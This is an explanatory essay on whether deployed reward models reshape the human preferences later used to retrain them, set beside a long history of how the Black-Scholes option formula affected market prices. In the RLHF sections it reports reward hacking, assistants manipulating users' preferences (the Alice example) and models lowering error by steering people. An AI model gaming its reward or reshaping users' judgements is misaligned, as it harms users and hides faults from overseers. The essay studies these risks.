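# When deployed preference models reshape the human preferences later used to train them

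## Reward models, preference data and how a loop can form

A reward model, also called a preference model, is a machine-learning model trained on human judgements to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

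In RLHF, a reward model learns people's preferences, and training shapes the assistant to suit them. Most accounts stop there, but people then use the assistant, often daily, and their preferences may change as a result. If developers train the next reward model on those people's judgements, it will learn preferences that the previous one helped to form. Researchers call a model's effect on the thing it describes performativity, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of machine-learning work on the subject, treats it as common wherever predictions concern people. The best-studied case comes from finance, where traders' use of an option-pricing formula changed the prices it described. It is harder to establish whether reward models affect human preferences in a similar way, because the effect would have to pass through several steps, any of which could fail.

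### From choices to scores

Preference data are the choices, ratings and reactions from which a reward model learns. Usually, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with a new deadline, the other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy, and the annotator picks the apology. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also describes other sources, including thumbs-up buttons and the pairs of answers that ChatGPT has sometimes shown users side by side. A choice between two responses records only that the person preferred one to the other, even if both were bad.

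To turn choices into scores, developers rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each response a number, r, and the chance that a person prefers A to B depends on the difference between the two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The logistic function converts the difference between A's and B's scores into the predicted chance that a person picks A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, that chance is 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

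Training shows the model many recorded choices and, for each one, applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the person picked, so a lower probability means a larger penalty. If the model scores A 1 point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when the person picks B. If 73 people in 100 pick A, a difference of 1 gives the lowest average penalty, so training tends to settle there. The model thus learns what share of people pick each response, but not that the 27 who picked B had a consistent taste for something else.

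Developers then use the reward model to train the assistant, which the technical literature calls the policy. The policy writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. So that the policy does not wander off into strange text, a penalty holds it near a reference model, typically the version of the assistant from before this stage. Training maximises

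average score − β × (divergence from the reference model)

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets its price.

According to Zeng and colleagues, the exact solution to this problem is for the policy to produce each response in proportion to its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(score/β). If A again scores one point higher than B, and the reference model produces them equally often, then with β at 1 the policy would write A in 73% of the cases where it writes one or the other. This matches the share of people who prefer A. With β at 0.5 the figure is 88%, and with β at 0.1 it is above 99.9%. Real training only approximates this solution, but a moderate majority among the people who gave judgements can still lead to nearly uniform responses for everyone who uses the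 product.

### The assumption that preferences come first

None of these formulas has a term for the assistant's effect on the people who judge it. In the standard notation, the recorded choices come from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the policy's parameters. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that existing alignment methods model a person's preferences as a single static function. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) says RLHF tacitly assumes that the reward model remains a valid target when users' preferences shift. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) says the field treats preferences as "stable, well-defined, and external to the system".

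Treating preferences as fixed is a reasonable enough simplification for one round of training. Annotators who compare summaries for a few weeks probably end with much the same taste in summaries as they started with. The assumption becomes doubtful when the same product goes through many rounds of training over several years and people use it between rounds.

It also assumes that people have a preference before anyone asks for one, which psychologists have disputed for decades. Paul Slovic used the term "construction of preference" for the view that people often have no stored ranking to report and instead form an answer on the spot from whatever the question makes salient. On this view, that is why more people choose a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate than the same treatment described as having a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not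 Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same effect in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot responses. They examined 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, each pair rated by one person, and in about 20% of them the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues classify the greeting ratings as showing no preference at all and the Kanye West ratings as showing a constructed one. They also acknowledge that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one, probably reflect stable preferences.

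If a question helps shape people's answers, whoever designs it has some control over those answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices follow a given preference model, which here means an assumed rule for how people choose, not a reward model. Participants compared short journeys by a vehicle that gained or lost points as it moved. Under one rule, people favour the journey that collected more points, and under another, the one with fewer bad decisions. Showing people the relevant calculation, or training them in a rule, brought their choices close to whichever rule the researchers had picked. Rewording the question worked only for some rules in some settings. The point values never changed, so the experiments altered how people expressed their preferences without changing what they were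 trying to achieve.

Constructed preferences make it more plausible that an assistant could shift people's judgements. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. But constructed preferences also make any such shift harder to demonstrate, because even people who have never used an assistant will give different answers on different days. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that preferences drift during labelling as well as after it.

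### The four links

For a deployed reward model to shape the preferences that train its successor, four things have to happen.

1. The policy carries the reward model's predictions to users. Users never see the reward model or its scores, only responses that training has selected to please it. An options trader could look up the formula's price and act on it. Someone talking to a chatbot has no such number to consult, so any influence has to travel through the length, tone, content and agreeableness of the responses.

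2. Use changes what people prefer. A person who reads bulleted answers every day may start to find ordinary paragraphs disorganised. The same person may also grow sick of bullets. Nothing in the mechanism fixes the direction.

3. The later judgements of these people enter the preference data. They can do so directly, when an application asks its users to rate or compare responses, though Lambert cautions that some companies use such ratings only to evaluate models. Professional annotators supply most of the data for the best-known models, and here the link would have to run through the assistants that annotators themselves use.

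4. The successor, meaning the next reward model or assistant, learns from those data. Some developers repeat this step often: *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot system whose reward model takes in each new batch of preference data as it arrives.

Developers commonly prefer to collect judgements on the current model's own outputs because, as Lambert explains, models differ in their writing habits and data from a similar model works better for training. People therefore choose between two responses from the same family of models. If earlier training has nearly eliminated a certain kind of response, people will rarely get the chance to choose it.

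Lambert and colleagues mention that a company may also reuse a private reward model to train its next assistant, a shortcut that bypasses people. The new assistant would then resemble the old one even if users' preferences had not changed, so similarity between successive assistants is poor evidence that the loop exists.

### Becoming accurate by moving people

The loop matters mainly because it can make a reward model look better than it is. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A to B before deployment, while the reward model predicts 73%. The model is overconfident, and its average penalty on this comparison is 0.71. Its developers train an assistant on it, and after people have used the assistant for a year, 73% of them prefer A. The reward model's parameters haven't changed, but its average penalty has fallen to 0.58, and it now correctly predicts which option a person prefers 73% of the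 time instead of 60%.

The usual check would not catch this. Developers most often test a reward model on judgements held out of the training data, and if those judgements come from the same changed population, the prediction will still appear correct. Lambert and colleagues put typical agreement between reward models and people at roughly 60 to 75%, so an apparent gain from the bottom of that range to near the top would look like the result of good engineering.

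*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways to lower error: learning, which fits the model to the data as they stand, and steering, which shifts the data to where the model fits. In the example, the whole improvement of 0.13 comes from steering. *Performative Power* (2022) adds that a firm with enough influence over a population can lower its error by moving people towards more predictable behaviour. Both works deal with predictors in general, and a reward model has less influence than most because it reaches people only through the policy. But ordinary training and retraining would be enough to cause steering, even if the developer doesn't intend it, provided that the four links hold.

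### Four things that resemble the loop

Average preferences can change even when no individual's preferences do. This is called composition change, and it happens when different people give feedback or the developer keeps different people's answers. Ghafouri and colleagues show this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. Removing the annotators with the most inconsistent ratings reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, although nobody had changed their mind. The less consistent half of the annotators had also been more lenient, by about 13 points out of 100. Similarly, if irritated users leave an assistant, its approval rating will rise because the remaining users are friendlier to it.

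Reward hacking is a failure of the policy. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines it as optimising for responses that have high predicted reward but not correspondingly high value to people, such as padded or repetitive text. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, as optimisation continues, the reward model's score typically keeps rising while people's actual preference for the responses levels off or declines. In the feedback loop, the score and people's preferences would converge, because people come to prefer what the model scores highly. Reward hacking can turn into this loop. If users got used to padding and began to reward it, the hacking would no longer show up in the statistics, even though nobody had fixed it.

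Model collapse concerns text, and it can occur without any human judgement. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) defines it as the degradation of generative models that train on more and more machine-made data. Common patterns take over, rare ones disappear, and the output loses variety, sometimes within a few generations. In the paper's formula, the training data at each round are a mixture of (1 − λ) parts human data and λ parts output from the previous model. The human data stay the same from round to round, which is why a generous supply of them is a standard remedy. This remedy could fail against the preference loop, because fresh human judgements would reflect the preferences that the deployed model had changed.

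The hardest case to classify is people learning what is good for them. A user who discovers that confident answers are often wrong may begin to prefer answers that admit doubt, and a later model trained on that preference learns something useful. If the user would have reached the same view with any assistant, or with none, the reward model did not cause the change and there is no loop. But if the assistant did cause it, all four links may be in place and the outcome may still be welcome. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to keep her satisfied instead soothes her worries about health, and she ends up eating badly but truly content. Her earlier self might be horrified. Carroll and colleagues show that the same influence, with the same mathematics, can look manipulative or desirable depending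 on the story told around it. A measurement could therefore establish that an assistant changed someone's preferences, and by how much, without settling whether the change harmed them.

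## How an option-pricing formula changed the prices it was meant to describe

Economists have an unusually good record of how closely one option-pricing formula matched market prices over time. Traders began using the formula in 1973, the Chicago exchange recorded the prices they traded at, and researchers tested the formula against such prices for two decades. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) argues that the formula succeeded because markets changed in ways that suited its assumptions and because traders used it in arbitrage, exploiting price discrepancies for a profit at little or no risk, rather than because it had discovered a pattern already in the prices.

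### What an option is worth

A call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a set price, called the strike price, on or before a set date. A put option gives the right to sell. Suppose a share trades at $35. An investor who owns it and buys a put with a strike price of $30 can lose at most $5 on the share, plus the cost of the put, however far the price falls. Someone who expects the share to rise might buy a call instead. The call costs a small fraction of the share's price, but the buyer loses everything they paid for it if the share doesn't rise. MacKenzie and Bamford recount in *Counterperformativity* that many people therefore thought options were little better than wagers.

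In work published in 1973, the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton showed that, under certain assumptions, the price of a call doesn't depend on how likely the share is to rise.

A simplified case shows why. A share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $90 at the end of the month, and borrowing is free. A call with a strike price of $100 will then pay either $20 or nothing. An investor can get the same result without the option by borrowing $60 and buying two-thirds of a share for $66.67. If the share goes to $120, the holding is worth $80, which leaves $20 after the investor repays the loan. If it goes to $90, the holding is worth $60, exactly enough to repay the loan. This portfolio takes $6.67 of the investor's own money, so the option must cost $6.67, however likely a rise is. If the option sold for $8, a trader could sell one, build the portfolio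 and keep $1.33 without risk.

Black, Scholes and Merton extended this reasoning to prices that move continuously, with a portfolio that the investor has to keep adjusting. For a call on a share that pays no dividend, the result is

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here C is the price of the option, S the price of the share, K the strike price, T the time left in years, r the riskless rate of interest, and σ the volatility, a measure of how widely the share's price fluctuates. N(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. The first term is the value of the shares in the matching portfolio, and the second is the loan. With the share and the strike price both at $100, six months left, interest at 5% and volatility at 20%, the shares are worth $59.77 and the loan is $52.88, so the option costs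 $6.89. With volatility at 30% it costs $9.63, because the holder gains more from a large rise than from a small one but loses no more from a large fall.

The model assumes that share prices follow a random walk in which extreme movements are very rare. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, lists other assumptions typical of such models: people can trade without paying commission or moving the price, borrow and lend at the same rate, and freely sell borrowed shares. None of these was realistic in 1973.

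### Implied volatility and the flat line

A trader can look up or closely estimate everything the formula needs except the volatility, because nobody can observe in advance how much the share will fluctuate before the option expires. Traders therefore run the formula backwards. They take the option's market price and find the volatility that would produce it, which they call the implied volatility. If the option in the example sells for $9.63, its implied volatility is 30%.

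Volatility is a property of the share, so if the formula is right, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices. In the example, a call with a strike price of $110 should cost $2.91 when the $100 call costs $6.89, since both prices then imply a volatility of 20%. If the $110 call sells for $3.50, its implied volatility is about 22%, and the formula can't be right about both options. A graph of implied volatility against strike price should therefore be a flat line, and anyone can check this without knowing the true volatility.

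### From poor fit to close fit, and back

When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973, Mathew Gladstein, of the securities firm Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, found call options trading 30 to 40% above the theoretical prices that Scholes and Merton had supplied under contract. He telephoned Scholes in a panic and said, "Your model is a joke." Scholes and Merton checked their figures and stood by them, and Gladstein rushed to ask his firm for more money to sell the overpriced options.

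Gladstein gave those percentages from memory in an interview 26 years later. *Do Economists Make Markets?* (MacKenzie, Muniesa and Siu, 2007) cites firmer evidence in the same direction. Black and Scholes had tested their formula on a broker's diaries from 1966 to 1969 and found that option sellers generally got favourable prices.

A few years later, the formula fit market prices closely. Mark Rubinstein, a financial economist who had traded options, examined trades and quotations in options on 30 large companies between 1976 and 1978. *Implied Binomial Trees* (Rubinstein, 1994) describes his method, which takes two options that differ only in strike price and finds the volatility at which the formula's percentage errors on the two are equal in size. Any other volatility would make one of the errors larger, so the formula must be wrong by at least this much on at least one of the options.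 This minimum error was typically about 2%. Rubinstein thought the formula was accurate enough for a working guide, but not for professionals who make markets in options.

Gladstein's figure and Rubinstein's measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't measure the improvement. Gladstein compared the level of prices with a forecast that depended on someone's estimate of volatility. Rubinstein tested only whether the line is flat, regardless of the level.

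When Rubinstein applied the test to options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the fit was even better in 1986 but then worsened sharply. The table gives the median error for each year, based on pairs of calls with strike prices about 9% below and 9% above the index.

| Year | Error as % of option price | Error in cents per $100 of the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.7 | 4 |
| 1987 | 1.6 | 12 |
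| 1988 | 7.0 | 55 |
| 1989 | 7.7 | 60 |
| 1990 | 11.2 | 91 |
| 1991 | 13.1 | 89 |
| 1992 | 15.3 | 86 |

The big jump came after 19 October 1987, when American share prices fell by about a fifth in one day. Only about a fifth of that year's trading days came after the crash, so the median for 1987 mostly reflects the months before it. A small part of the deterioration may therefore have started earlier.

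The errors had a consistent direction. In 1986 implied volatility fell only from about 18.5% to 17% across this range of strike prices, but in 1992 it fell from about 19% to 12.5%. Options with low strike prices, including the puts that protect investors against a crash, had become expensive compared with the rest. Traders call this slope in implied volatility the skew, or the smile. *The volatility smile and its implied tree* shows it in S&P 500 options on 31 January 1994, and MacKenzie and Bamford report that implied volatility has never returned to being flat across strike prices.

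### How the formula reached prices

Gladstein's dealings on the first day show the simplest way the formula could affect prices. Anyone who trusted it would sell options it showed to be too expensive, which would push their prices down. Sellers who thought the formula's prices were too low had to match them or lose the business. Competition could therefore make the formula affect the prices charged by people who disagreed with it, or who had never even heard of it. MacKenzie and colleagues mention a trader who was still being asked "What's this Black-Scholes?" in the early 1980s.

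Traders made deals on crowded floors by shouting and using hand signals. Nobody could use a computer there, and most traders found programmable calculators too slow, since a few seconds' delay could lose them a deal. They used the formula's prices on paper instead. Fischer Black ran a service that calculated the prices by computer and mailed photocopied sheets to subscribers each month. In 1975, a subscription for one share with one estimate of volatility cost $15 a month, and sheets for 100 shares with three estimates per share cost $300. Traders rolled the sheets into tight cylinders so they could find a price with a quick squint. When Rubinstein began trading on the Pacific Stock Exchange in San Francisco in 1976, he compared the prices on the screen at the busiest trading spot with those on the sheet and found them identical.

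Such a close match was unusual, and Black had competitors. By 1979 a standard handbook for options traders listed 15 advisory services. Five of them, including Black's, based their prices on the formula or a variant of it, and four used statistical analyses of past prices. MacKenzie and colleagues suggest that the formula won out because economists vouched for it, its inventors had published it in full, and traders had to think about only one uncertain number, whereas one rival model had six coefficients to estimate. Gary Gastineau, the handbook's author, believed that the formula undervalued options and had helped develop a model to correct it. But he reserved that model for certain clients, so he recommended Black's sheets to everyone else.

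The sheets also helped traders with a form of arbitrage called spreading, which is the most specific mechanism by which the formula led to the flat line. A trader looked for two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, bought the one with the lower volatility and sold the other. To protect the position against small movements in the share price, the trader adjusted the size of each side using the delta, another number on the sheet, which gives the change in an option's price for a small change in the share's. In an example from Black's instructions to subscribers, the January option has a delta of 15 and the April option a delta of 30, so the trader trades two January contracts for every April one.

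Buying the cheap option tends to raise its price and selling the expensive one tends to lower it, so their implied volatilities move together. When the two options differ in strike price, spreading removes the discrepancy that Rubinstein's test measures. The formula may therefore have passed its main test partly because traders had been using it to correct the prices being tested. MacKenzie and colleagues call the evidence for this circumstantial. They show that spreading was common and that implied volatility was flat across strike prices, but not how much flatter spreading made it.

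The formula also became part of how the exchanges worked. A clearing firm guarantees its traders' deals and inherits their debts if they go bankrupt, so it needs to know what risks they are running. A trader might hold dozens of different options, but the firm could add up their deltas to get a single figure for the trader's exposure to a given share. Traders whose clearing firms watched this figure had to pay attention to the formula whether they believed in it or not. Firms may not have enforced limits on this exposure very strictly in the 1970s and 1980s, because a trader who disliked the limits could move to a more relaxed firm.

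Finally, the theory made options respectable. Before the Chicago exchange opened, one regulator compared options to marijuana and thalidomide. Burton Rissman, the exchange's former counsel, credits the formula with ending the association with gambling, because it let people describe options trading as hedging and efficient pricing. Respectability and lower prices brought more trade. The higher volume cut the cost of each deal, which made smaller price discrepancies worth exploiting.

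Other changes with little connection to the formula had the same effect. The New York Stock Exchange abolished fixed commissions in 1975, which made it cheaper to adjust a portfolio. In 1982 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced S&P 500 futures, which let people in effect buy or sell the whole index at little cost, without the usual obstacles to selling borrowed shares. When index options followed in 1983, the market already matched the model's assumptions far more closely than it had in 1973. The formula's fit would probably have improved somewhat even if nobody had used it to trade.

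### MacKenzie's four types

MacKenzie distinguishes four types of performativity, which range from the mere use of a theory to effects that change how accurate the theory is.

Generic performativity requires only that people outside universities use a theory. Such use is easy to establish but may make little difference. The American government used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, in its auctions of radio frequencies, but two critics whom MacKenzie cites suggest in effect that the auctions would have turned out much the same without it.

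Using a model counts as effective performativity only if it makes a difference. Implied volatility is a good example, since no one can calculate it without an option-pricing model. O'Connor and Associates, a Chicago trading firm, used it to coordinate its traders on several exchanges. One trader might signal that he could buy options on the oil company Arco "on a 15", meaning at an implied volatility of 15%, while a colleague in San Francisco could buy options on another oil company on a 13. Staff at headquarters could immediately compare the two offers and tell the Arco trader to hold off. The model let the firm coordinate its traders in a way it otherwise could not have, whether or not this made the model more accurate.

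Barnesian performativity is the special case in which using a model makes the world more like the model. Barnes's own examples include paper money, which is money because people treat it as money. In the options market, spreading is an example if it did flatten the line. MacKenzie does not claim that just any formula could have succeeded this way. A formula that gave double the correct price would have lost its users money until they dropped it. The sociologist Kieran Healy goes further, arguing that the formula thrived partly because it was a real discovery about how to price options.

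Counterperformativity is the reverse effect, in which using a model makes the world less like it. The term applies only when the model's use causes its predictions to fail, not when the model was wrong all along. The philosophical paper *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?* classifies effects in both directions as "reflexive", since in each case a claim alters its own accuracy. MacKenzie's main candidate for counterperformativity is the use of option theory to protect investors against falling share prices.

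### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

Puts protect investors against a fall in share prices, but they are expensive. In 1976 Hayne Leland, a financial economist at Berkeley, realised that investors could do without them, because in theory a changing mixture of shares and cash would give the same protection. The technique became known as portfolio insurance. As share prices boomed in the 1980s, more and more large investors hired Leland's firm or its competitors to protect their gains.

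The recipe requires selling when prices fall. Suppose an investor wants to insure 100 shares, now at $100 each, against dropping below $90 over the next six months, with interest at 5% and volatility at 20% as before. Under the formula, the investor holds 84 shares and keeps the rest in cash. If the price immediately drops to $90, the investor has to sell 24 shares, leaving 60. If it immediately drops further to $80, the investor has to sell another 32, leaving 28.

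This causes no difficulty for a single investor, whose sales barely affect the price. But the model assumes that people can trade any amount without moving the price, and that assumption fails when enough investors follow the recipe. Their sales push the price down, and the lower price requires them to sell more. Traders call this a gamma trap, after gamma, the rate at which an option's delta changes as the underlying asset's price moves.

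On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell by 20%. Futures on the index, portfolio insurers' main instrument, fell by 29%. MacKenzie and Bamford cite a calculation that a fall of that size has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶⁰ under the formula's model of share prices. That day, a trader at Leland's firm told his bosses that making all the sales the strategy required would drive prices to zero.

The danger went beyond share prices. At the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, buyers of index futures owed sellers about twenty times the $120 million that changed hands on a normal day. At around seven the next morning, $400 million was still missing, and a bank agreed to cover it three minutes before trading was due to start. Leo Melamed, who ran the negotiations for the exchange, feared that failure would cause a depression.

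For the formula to have destroyed its own accuracy, portfolio insurance must have deepened the crash, and the crash must have changed how people priced options. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. The errors in Rubinstein's table jump in 1988, and people had a clear motive to pay more for protection. Implied volatilities typically tripled or quadrupled in the week of the crash, so anyone who already held puts against a large fall made an enormous profit. Rubinstein called the new pattern "crash-o-phobia", but he presented the link to the crash as a tempting hypothesis and did not test it.

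Portfolio insurers sold heavily into a falling market, but so did others, and many people had expected some kind of correction. MacKenzie concludes that it seems impossible to determine how much difference portfolio insurance made. The size of the fall doesn't settle the matter either, because researchers in the 1960s had already found that large movements in share prices were far more common than the bell curve allows. The model was therefore wrong about extreme events before anyone traded on it. Only the part of the fall caused by the insurers' selling would count as counterperformative.

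MacKenzie and Bamford describe another way the same result came about, in the banking crisis of 2007–08. Credit-rating agencies used mathematical models to judge how safe bundles of mortgages and other debts were, and let the banks that assembled the bundles download the software. Banks could then search for the highest-yielding bundle that would still earn a good rating. Because a higher yield generally means a higher risk, this was in effect a search for the riskiest debts that could earn one. Default rates on securities backed by risky mortgages turned out to be around a hundred times higher than one agency had assumed in 2006. MacKenzie and Bamford consider those assumptions defensible given earlier experience, but argue that banks made them false by building securities to exploit them.

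### Mandelbrot's models at the clearinghouse

Portfolio insurers and rating agencies did not want to undermine their models, but MacKenzie and Bamford also describe an institution that adopted a model in the hope that using it would make the world less like the model.

In the 1960s the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot argued that the bell curve was wrong for price movements because it made extreme ones far too rare. He proposed using a family of distributions that his teacher Paul Lévy had identified. A number called alpha, above 0 and no greater than 2, sets how common extreme events are. At 2 the distribution is the bell curve, and the lower the number, the more frequent the extremes. For any alpha below 2 the variance, the usual measure of a distribution's spread, is infinite. Most standard statistical methods in economics then stop working, and financial economists dropped the idea after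 a brief period of interest.

MacKenzie was therefore surprised to find the Options Clearing Corporation using Lévy's distributions when he did research in Chicago in 1999 and 2000. The corporation stands between the buyer and the seller of every option that trades on an American exchange, and if it failed, organised options trading in the country would collapse. It protects itself by requiring deposits, known as margin, from the firms that deal with it, and it uses a mathematical model of risk to set the size of those deposits.

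The corporation's staff had come to think it was dangerous to base that model on the bell curve. When prices are calm, the estimated variance is low and so are the deposits. An extreme movement is almost impossible under the bell curve, so when one happens the estimate leaps and the corporation has to demand much more money from everyone, which can make an already volatile market more volatile. If the distribution already includes extreme movements, a single crash barely changes the estimates and the required deposits don't suddenly rise. A model that gives crashes a higher probability could therefore help to prevent one. After careful statistical work, the corporation's analysts chose an alpha of around 1.65.

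MacKenzie and Bamford call this deliberate counterperformativity. Their evidence is the corporation's reasoning, drawn partly from an interview with someone who worked there. They don't measure how much calmer the market became as a result.

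## What it takes to show that a model made itself true

A model may fit the world because people's use of it changed the world, because it was right all along, or because something else changed at about the same time. MacKenzie's history of option pricing allows for all three explanations, and his critics have argued for each of them. They also disagree about how well the option pricing formula ever fit. *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) quotes the economist Stephen Ross, who judged in 1987, the year of the stock market crash, that option pricing theory explained the data better than any other theory in economics.

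### How much has to come true

Markets consist of things people do, so any economic theory that people use is in some sense part of the market. Healy finds performativity of this kind "not very interesting" because it holds for every social practice. Two other critics, cited in Sotiropoulos and Rutterford's *Performativity and Financial Markets* (2014), call the weak version of the thesis "trivially true" and the strong version "too demanding". The claim worth testing, which lies between these versions, is that traders' use of the formula moved prices closer to its predictions than they would otherwise have been.

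Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, argues that the formula never became self-fulfilling. He takes the crash of 1987 as proof that the financial world never fit the theory behind the formula. He is right about the theory's assumptions, since nothing options traders did could make shares behave as the model assumed. But Barnesian performativity requires only a closer match between model and market, and in 1986 index option prices matched the formula very closely. Traders could bring option prices into line with the formula even though its assumptions stayed false.

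In *Performativity*, Mäki (2013) objects to the word itself, which the philosopher J. L. Austin used for utterances that carry out an action. Someone who says "I promise" in the right circumstances makes a promise by saying it, rather than causing one to come afterwards. Publishing the formula did not in itself make any option cost $6.89. Traders had to learn about it, buy the sheets and act on them, and each of these steps is an ordinary cause with an ordinary effect. Mäki adds that physics "performs" bridges on MacKenzie's definitions, since engineers use it and their use of it makes a difference.

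MacKenzie and Bamford half concede Mäki's point when they write that a model can do things as an utterance can, "albeit in quite a different way". Mäki explicitly leaves aside whether the evidence supports the claims about markets, so his objection doesn't refute them, but it does affect what evidence they need. A causal claim, unlike a claim that someone made a promise, requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. MacKenzie accepts this in a passage Mäki quotes, which says that the theory's use counts as effective only if economic processes with it differ from those without it. Interviews with traders can show in detail how they used the formula, but not what prices would have been if nobody had used it.

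### Was the formula simply right?

In *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics*, Felin and Foss (2008) accept that the formula changed option prices, but they think it did so because it came closer than its rivals to what options were really worth. Einstein did not create the nature he described, they argue, and he could not have made a false description come true. They also point out that economists long assumed people know every choice open to them and all its consequences, and that the influence of economics has not made this true.

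In *How and Why Theories Matter*, Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2009) reply that the formula described prices badly when it first appeared and became more accurate once traders had sheets and software based on it. They agree that no theory can make people omniscient. But people can choose to behave more selfishly, so a theory that assumes selfishness might still change how they act.

Both camps accept that a formula can't make itself true if it is too far wrong. MacKenzie, whom Healy quotes, rejects the "crude claim" that any formula would have made itself true if people with enough authority had proposed it. He gives the example of a doubled price. For the six-month call, buyers would then pay $13.78 for something that sellers could match for $6.89, and competition between sellers would soon bring the price down.

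The disagreement is about how much error can persist in a market, which probably depends on how often the error costs anyone money. The formula greatly underestimated the chance of a crash, but a trader who sold crash protection at the formula's price might not have noticed a problem until October 1987. In 1986, market prices closely matched the formula even in how they treated crash risk. This is awkward for Felin and Foss, because the formula was wrong about that risk, so its truth can't explain the match. Traders' use of the formula could explain it, although they may also have underestimated crashes independently.

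Felin has a separate complaint about counterperformativity. His co-author quotes it in a blog post, Foss (2006), *Pomo Periscope VI*, written before Foss had read MacKenzie's book. Felin finds it "suspiciously convenient for retrospective story-telling" that there is a label whether prices move towards a model or away from it. MacKenzie's definition guards against this by requiring that the model's use cause prices to move away. But someone then has to demonstrate the cause, and MacKenzie himself thinks that is impossible for portfolio insurance and the 1987 crash. The crash therefore can't count as a confirmed case of counterperformativity, and to that extent Felin is right.

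### Option prices before the formula

Market prices may also have moved closer to the formula's prices simply because trading became easier and cheaper. If so, prices in older markets should show how close traders could get without the formula.

Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, calculated implied volatilities for January 1873 to June 1875, about a century before the formula was published. He used New York brokers' weekly quotations for one-month options on roughly a dozen shares, mostly in railways. He checked for seven regularities known from modern markets, such as higher implied volatility for shares that fluctuate more, and found all seven. Early traders also understood hedging. In 1902 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that London dealers who sold a call immediately bought half the shares it covered, which is about what the formula recommends when the strike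 price is close to the share price.

The big difference was that options were more expensive in the 1870s. For a share with an actual volatility of 30%, Mixon estimates an implied volatility of 54% in the 1870s and 36% on a modern exchange. Ignoring interest, a one-month option on a $100 share would have cost about $6.20 then and would cost about $4.10 now. In the 1870s a few wealthy men sold options, while small speculators could only buy them. Mixon argues that when many more people could sell, they accepted less compensation for the risk.

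To find out when the change happened, Mixon followed options on McDonald's shares from 1971 to 1990. The gap between implied and actual volatility averaged 16.2% before the Chicago exchange opened and 1.2% afterwards, and he saw little evidence of a break at any other time. But Black and Scholes published their formula the same year the exchange opened, so the two effects are hard to separate. Mixon's sources also changed at the opening, from options that dealers advertised in newspapers to prices from the exchange, which may account for some of the drop. He attributes most of the change to the exchange but still concludes that Barnesian performativity occurred, because prices moved closer to the formula. That doesn't follow, because if the exchange brought prices down, they would have moved towards the formula whether or not anyone was using it.

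In at least one market, option prices were close to the formula's decades before the formula existed. John Maynard Keynes speculated in metals, and his papers record the details. In February 1922 he paid 27s 6d a ton for a three-month call on 50 tons of copper at £58 10s a ton. In May he exercised it and sold the copper at £62 2s 6d a ton, making £112 10s before commission. Chambers and Saleuddin (2019), in *Commodity Option Pricing Efficiency Before Black Scholes Merton*, compared 135 of his copper and tin trades from 1921 to 1931 with the formula's prices and found an average difference of 15%. They give average differences of 12% for modern markets and 32 to 50% for stock options in the 1870s and early twentieth century.

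Chambers and Saleuddin suggest that Keynes's market did better than the old stock markets partly because metal dealers could easily sell what they did not yet own. That supports Mixon's view that the ability to sell matters more than the formula. But all of Keynes's options had strike prices equal to the current price of the metal, so they can't show whether implied volatility was flat across strike prices. In Mixon's data from the 1870s it usually wasn't, and the average slope changed direction more than once. The evidence from the older markets therefore weakens the case that the formula lowered the general level of option prices, but it doesn't explain the flat line.

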